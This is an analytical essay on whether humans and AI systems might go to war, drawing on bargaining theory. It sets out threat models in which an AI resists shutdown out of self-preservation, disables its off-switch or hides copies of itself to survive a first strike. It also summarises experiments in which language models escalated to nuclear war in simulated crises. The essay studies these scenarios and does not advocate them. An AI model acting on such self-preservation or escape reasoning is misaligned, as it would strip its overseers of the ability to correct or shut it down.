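In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on machines that carry out their instructions in disastrous ways, and have neglected the possibility that an AGI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. This argument assumes that the AI cares about continuing to exist, though perhaps only because it can achieve almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. The AI's motive is preemptive if it thinks people are about to switch it off, and preventive if it thinks they may do so in several years, when they have better tools for controlling it.

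An off-switch gives whoever acts first a large advantage. Suppose the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning if it disables the switch before people use it, and no chance if people use it first. Suppose also that each side would lose 0.1 of the value of whatever they were disputing by fighting. The AI would demand at least 0.2 of that value, and people would concede at most 0.1. No peaceful division is safe, because the first-strike advantage of 0.3 is greater than the combined losses of 0.2.

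Software can run in many places at once, and copies of the AI that people couldn't find could survive a first strike, as a submarine fleet can. If these copies gave the AI a 0.15 chance of winning even after people had struck first, its first-strike advantage would fall to 0.15. Any division that gave it between 0.2 and 0.25 would then be safe. Hidden copies would also put both sides under less pressure to act quickly in a crisis, since the AI could survive a mistaken attack and people would gain less from attacking.

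But hidden copies would make prevention more urgent. People who expected an AI to make copies of itself that they could never find would have to act before it did, much as Israel wanted to bomb Osirak before Iraq fuelled the reactor. If the copies could obtain computing power elsewhere, people would also lose their main means of slowing the AI's growth. An AI that spread itself widely for protection could therefore provoke the attack it was trying to guard against.

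A surviving copy is also less useful than a surviving missile. It needs computers to run on, and people could switch off or disconnect many of those too. It might have different instructions or memories from the original and refuse to continue the fight, a risk states do not normally face with their submarines.

Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread. He describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If one side fights without limits while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side should then hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can often rely on shared limits, such as sparing each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians for an enemy to spare, and their data centres may be in our cities. A side might then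 fight without limits because it feared the other would, which resembles preemption within a war that has already begun.

He suggests creating such limits artificially. People could pair each human city with a cluster of computers, so that an attack on one would bring an attack on the other, or they could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a clear boundary, but it would also let the AI systems build data centres beyond people's control, which would itself be a large power shift.

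### What trade would change

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose a different remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AI systems each do best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. Their situation resembles that of Fearon's gunslingers, so the motive is closer to preemption than to prevention, although each side would attack even if it had nothing to fear. The argument holds only if a single attack can decide the conflict and neither side has much to gain from the other in peacetime.

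Salib and Goldstein would change the second condition by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that a right to humane treatment would not be enough, because it would give the two sides no reason to deal with each other. If AI systems had economic rights, the two sides could make many small, profitable exchanges, and either side would lose the profits from all future exchanges if it attacked.

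How well trade prevents an attack depends on how much the AI values the future. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to an AI that cares as much about later years as about this one, and an attempt to seize control is worth 5 on average. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that people will shut the AI down, it can expect 10 from trading, so it trades. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect only 2, so it attacks. Property is of little use to an AI that expects its owner to delete it, so people would have to make credible commitments both to trade with the AI and to let it survive.

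Trade is less helpful against a power shift. Courts run by people could reduce an AI's fear of its developer by protecting it, but they could not protect people from an AI that had grown strong enough to ignore their rulings. Such an AI might also no longer need anything that people could sell it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore reassures the AI more than it reassures people, unless trade remains worth more to the AI than what it could take by force.

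The two motives also respond differently to patience. An AI that cares about the distant future has more to lose by ending a profitable relationship, so patience discourages surprise attacks. But a patient side that is losing power gives more weight to the bad terms it will get later, and Krainin showed that this can lead it to fight over even a slow shift in power. Observers can at least guess how many years ahead a government's leaders look. An AI might care only about finishing a task this week, or might care equally about every century to come, and its developers might not know which.

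### Games played by people

Laboratory experiments can separate the motives more clearly than history can. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) studied preemption with a game in which a player can pay a small sum to make another player lose a larger one and be unable to strike back. Attacking never earns the attacker money. People attacked more often when both players could attack than when only they could, which suggests that many of them acted out of fear.

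Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied prevention with a two-stage game in which only the declining player can start a war, so it has no attack to fear. In each stage, the rising player proposes how to divide 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes all 20 tokens, and each player pays 5 tokens to fight. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second.

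A war in the first stage is therefore worth 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage and has no reason to offer anything in the next, so theory predicts war every time. Abbink and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They ran the seven versions in the table with 470 participants in Nanjing, who played 20 rounds each. The last column covers rounds in which the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage.

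| Version of the game | What theory predicts | How often the declining player attacked in the first stage | How often it attacked after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Declining player's early chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Rising player can bind itself to a later offer | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Players can exchange messages first | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
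| Players keep the same partner and role | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

A smaller power shift, a binding promise and a higher cost of war all reduced the number of wars, as Fearon's model predicts. But the model predicts either war every time or peace every time in each version of the game, and most versions produced a mixture. Attacks almost disappeared only in the later rounds of the version where fighting cost 9 tokens. In the basic game, the declining player gains only one token on average by fighting, and many people would rather have a certain 10 tokens than gamble for 11. When fighting cost 1 token, war was worth 15 tokens and players gambled much more often.

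Binding promises cut the rate of war by only about 12 percentage points, partly because the rising player offered too little in 42 percent of cases. Even when it offered at least the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from war, the declining player attacked about a third of the time. Non-binding conversation helped more. According to Abbink and colleagues, the players often used it to agree on an equal split.

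In an earlier experiment with a repeated game about shifting power, summarised by Abbink and colleagues, the political scientist Dustin Tingley (2011) found more preventive wars when the future counted for more, as theory predicts. Both experiments support the view that a power shift can cause fighting without any fear of attack. They also suggest that human players keep the peace partly through a sense of fairness, which the theoretical models leave out and an AI system might not share. The stakes were small (participants in Nanjing earned about $10 each in the main versions), so the percentages are weak evidence of how often governments would go to war.

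### Crises played by language models

Governments might use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise on a crisis or to play an enemy in a war game. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested what makes such models favour military action. He wrote five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as the chance of victory, expected deaths and public support, to produce 640 descriptions. He gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 times and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how definitely it would order an invasion.

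One of the seven facts was whether the window of opportunity was closing soon or would stay open for a year. This was the closest the experiment came to a preventive motive. A closing window raised the average rating by only about 1 point, compared with 26 for high public support and 23 for a high chance of victory. Chupilkin then gave one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, to four other models.

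| Model | Average rating | Effect of a closing window | Effect of a high chance of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | −1.2 | +24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | −0.5 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | +19.3 | −7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +1.8 | +9.4 |

Public support raised every model's rating. The preventive motive, a closing window, was the strongest influence on Claude Sonnet 3.5 but made little or no difference to the others, though Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models. Sonnet was also less willing to invade when victory was likely, a result odd enough that Chupilkin thinks it may have struggled with the scenario.

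The wording limits what we can learn from the test about either motive. A closing window might mean that the enemy is growing stronger, or that good weather is about to end. The scenario called "preemptive war" describes a country that may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, which would normally be a reason for preventive war. In another scenario, the model's country is asked to defend an island, Country B, against a neighbour, but the final question is still whether to invade Country B. That scenario received the highest ratings of the five, and it is hard to know whether those ratings reflect support for defending the island or for invading it.

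In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side usually gained territory. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

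Payne included separate scenarios for the two motives. In one, called First Strike Fear, each side worries that the other may attack first. In the others, called Power Transition, one state is rising and the other declining. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two. In Power Transition, it lost all three of its games against other models and never went beyond limited use of nuclear weapons. In First Strike Fear, it went as far as a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war, and in one game a simulated accident escalated that warning to all-out war.

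The comparison does not show whether fear of attack affects a language model more than fear of decline, because the scenarios also differed in another way. First Strike Fear had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose, and Power Transition did not. GPT-5.2 was aggressive in every scenario with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

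The choice of model mattered as much as the scenario. In the First Strike Fear scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time any model did so. In the same scenario, Claude reasoned much as Schelling did, noticing that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it reduced its level of force. But Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, more than any other model.

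According to Payne, in every Power Transition game the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted, but the instructions had given them the idea. In one game Claude, playing the rising state, explained that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Repeating a phrase from the instructions is weak evidence that a model would find a preventive motive on its own. The instructions had also given the phrase to the side with less reason to hurry, since in Fearon's model the declining side faces a last chance and the rising side does better by waiting.

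None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. If AI agents behaved this way when acting for governments, a bargaining range would be of little use, because a deal requires somebody to accept less than they want. The result may partly reflect the rules, which rewarded aggression with territory and gave the models no treaty to sign. Developers have also replaced all the models in both studies with newer ones, which may behave differently.

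No experiment described here, with people or with language models, varies the first-strike advantage and the power shift separately in the same game. That would take four versions of the game, with neither, with only the first-strike advantage, with only the power shift, and with both. The numbers could come from the earlier example where a first-strike advantage and a power shift of 0.15 were each safe alone but not together. Researchers testing language models would also have to give every version the same deadline and try several wordings of each, since a change in deadline or wording might affect the results more than the motives do.
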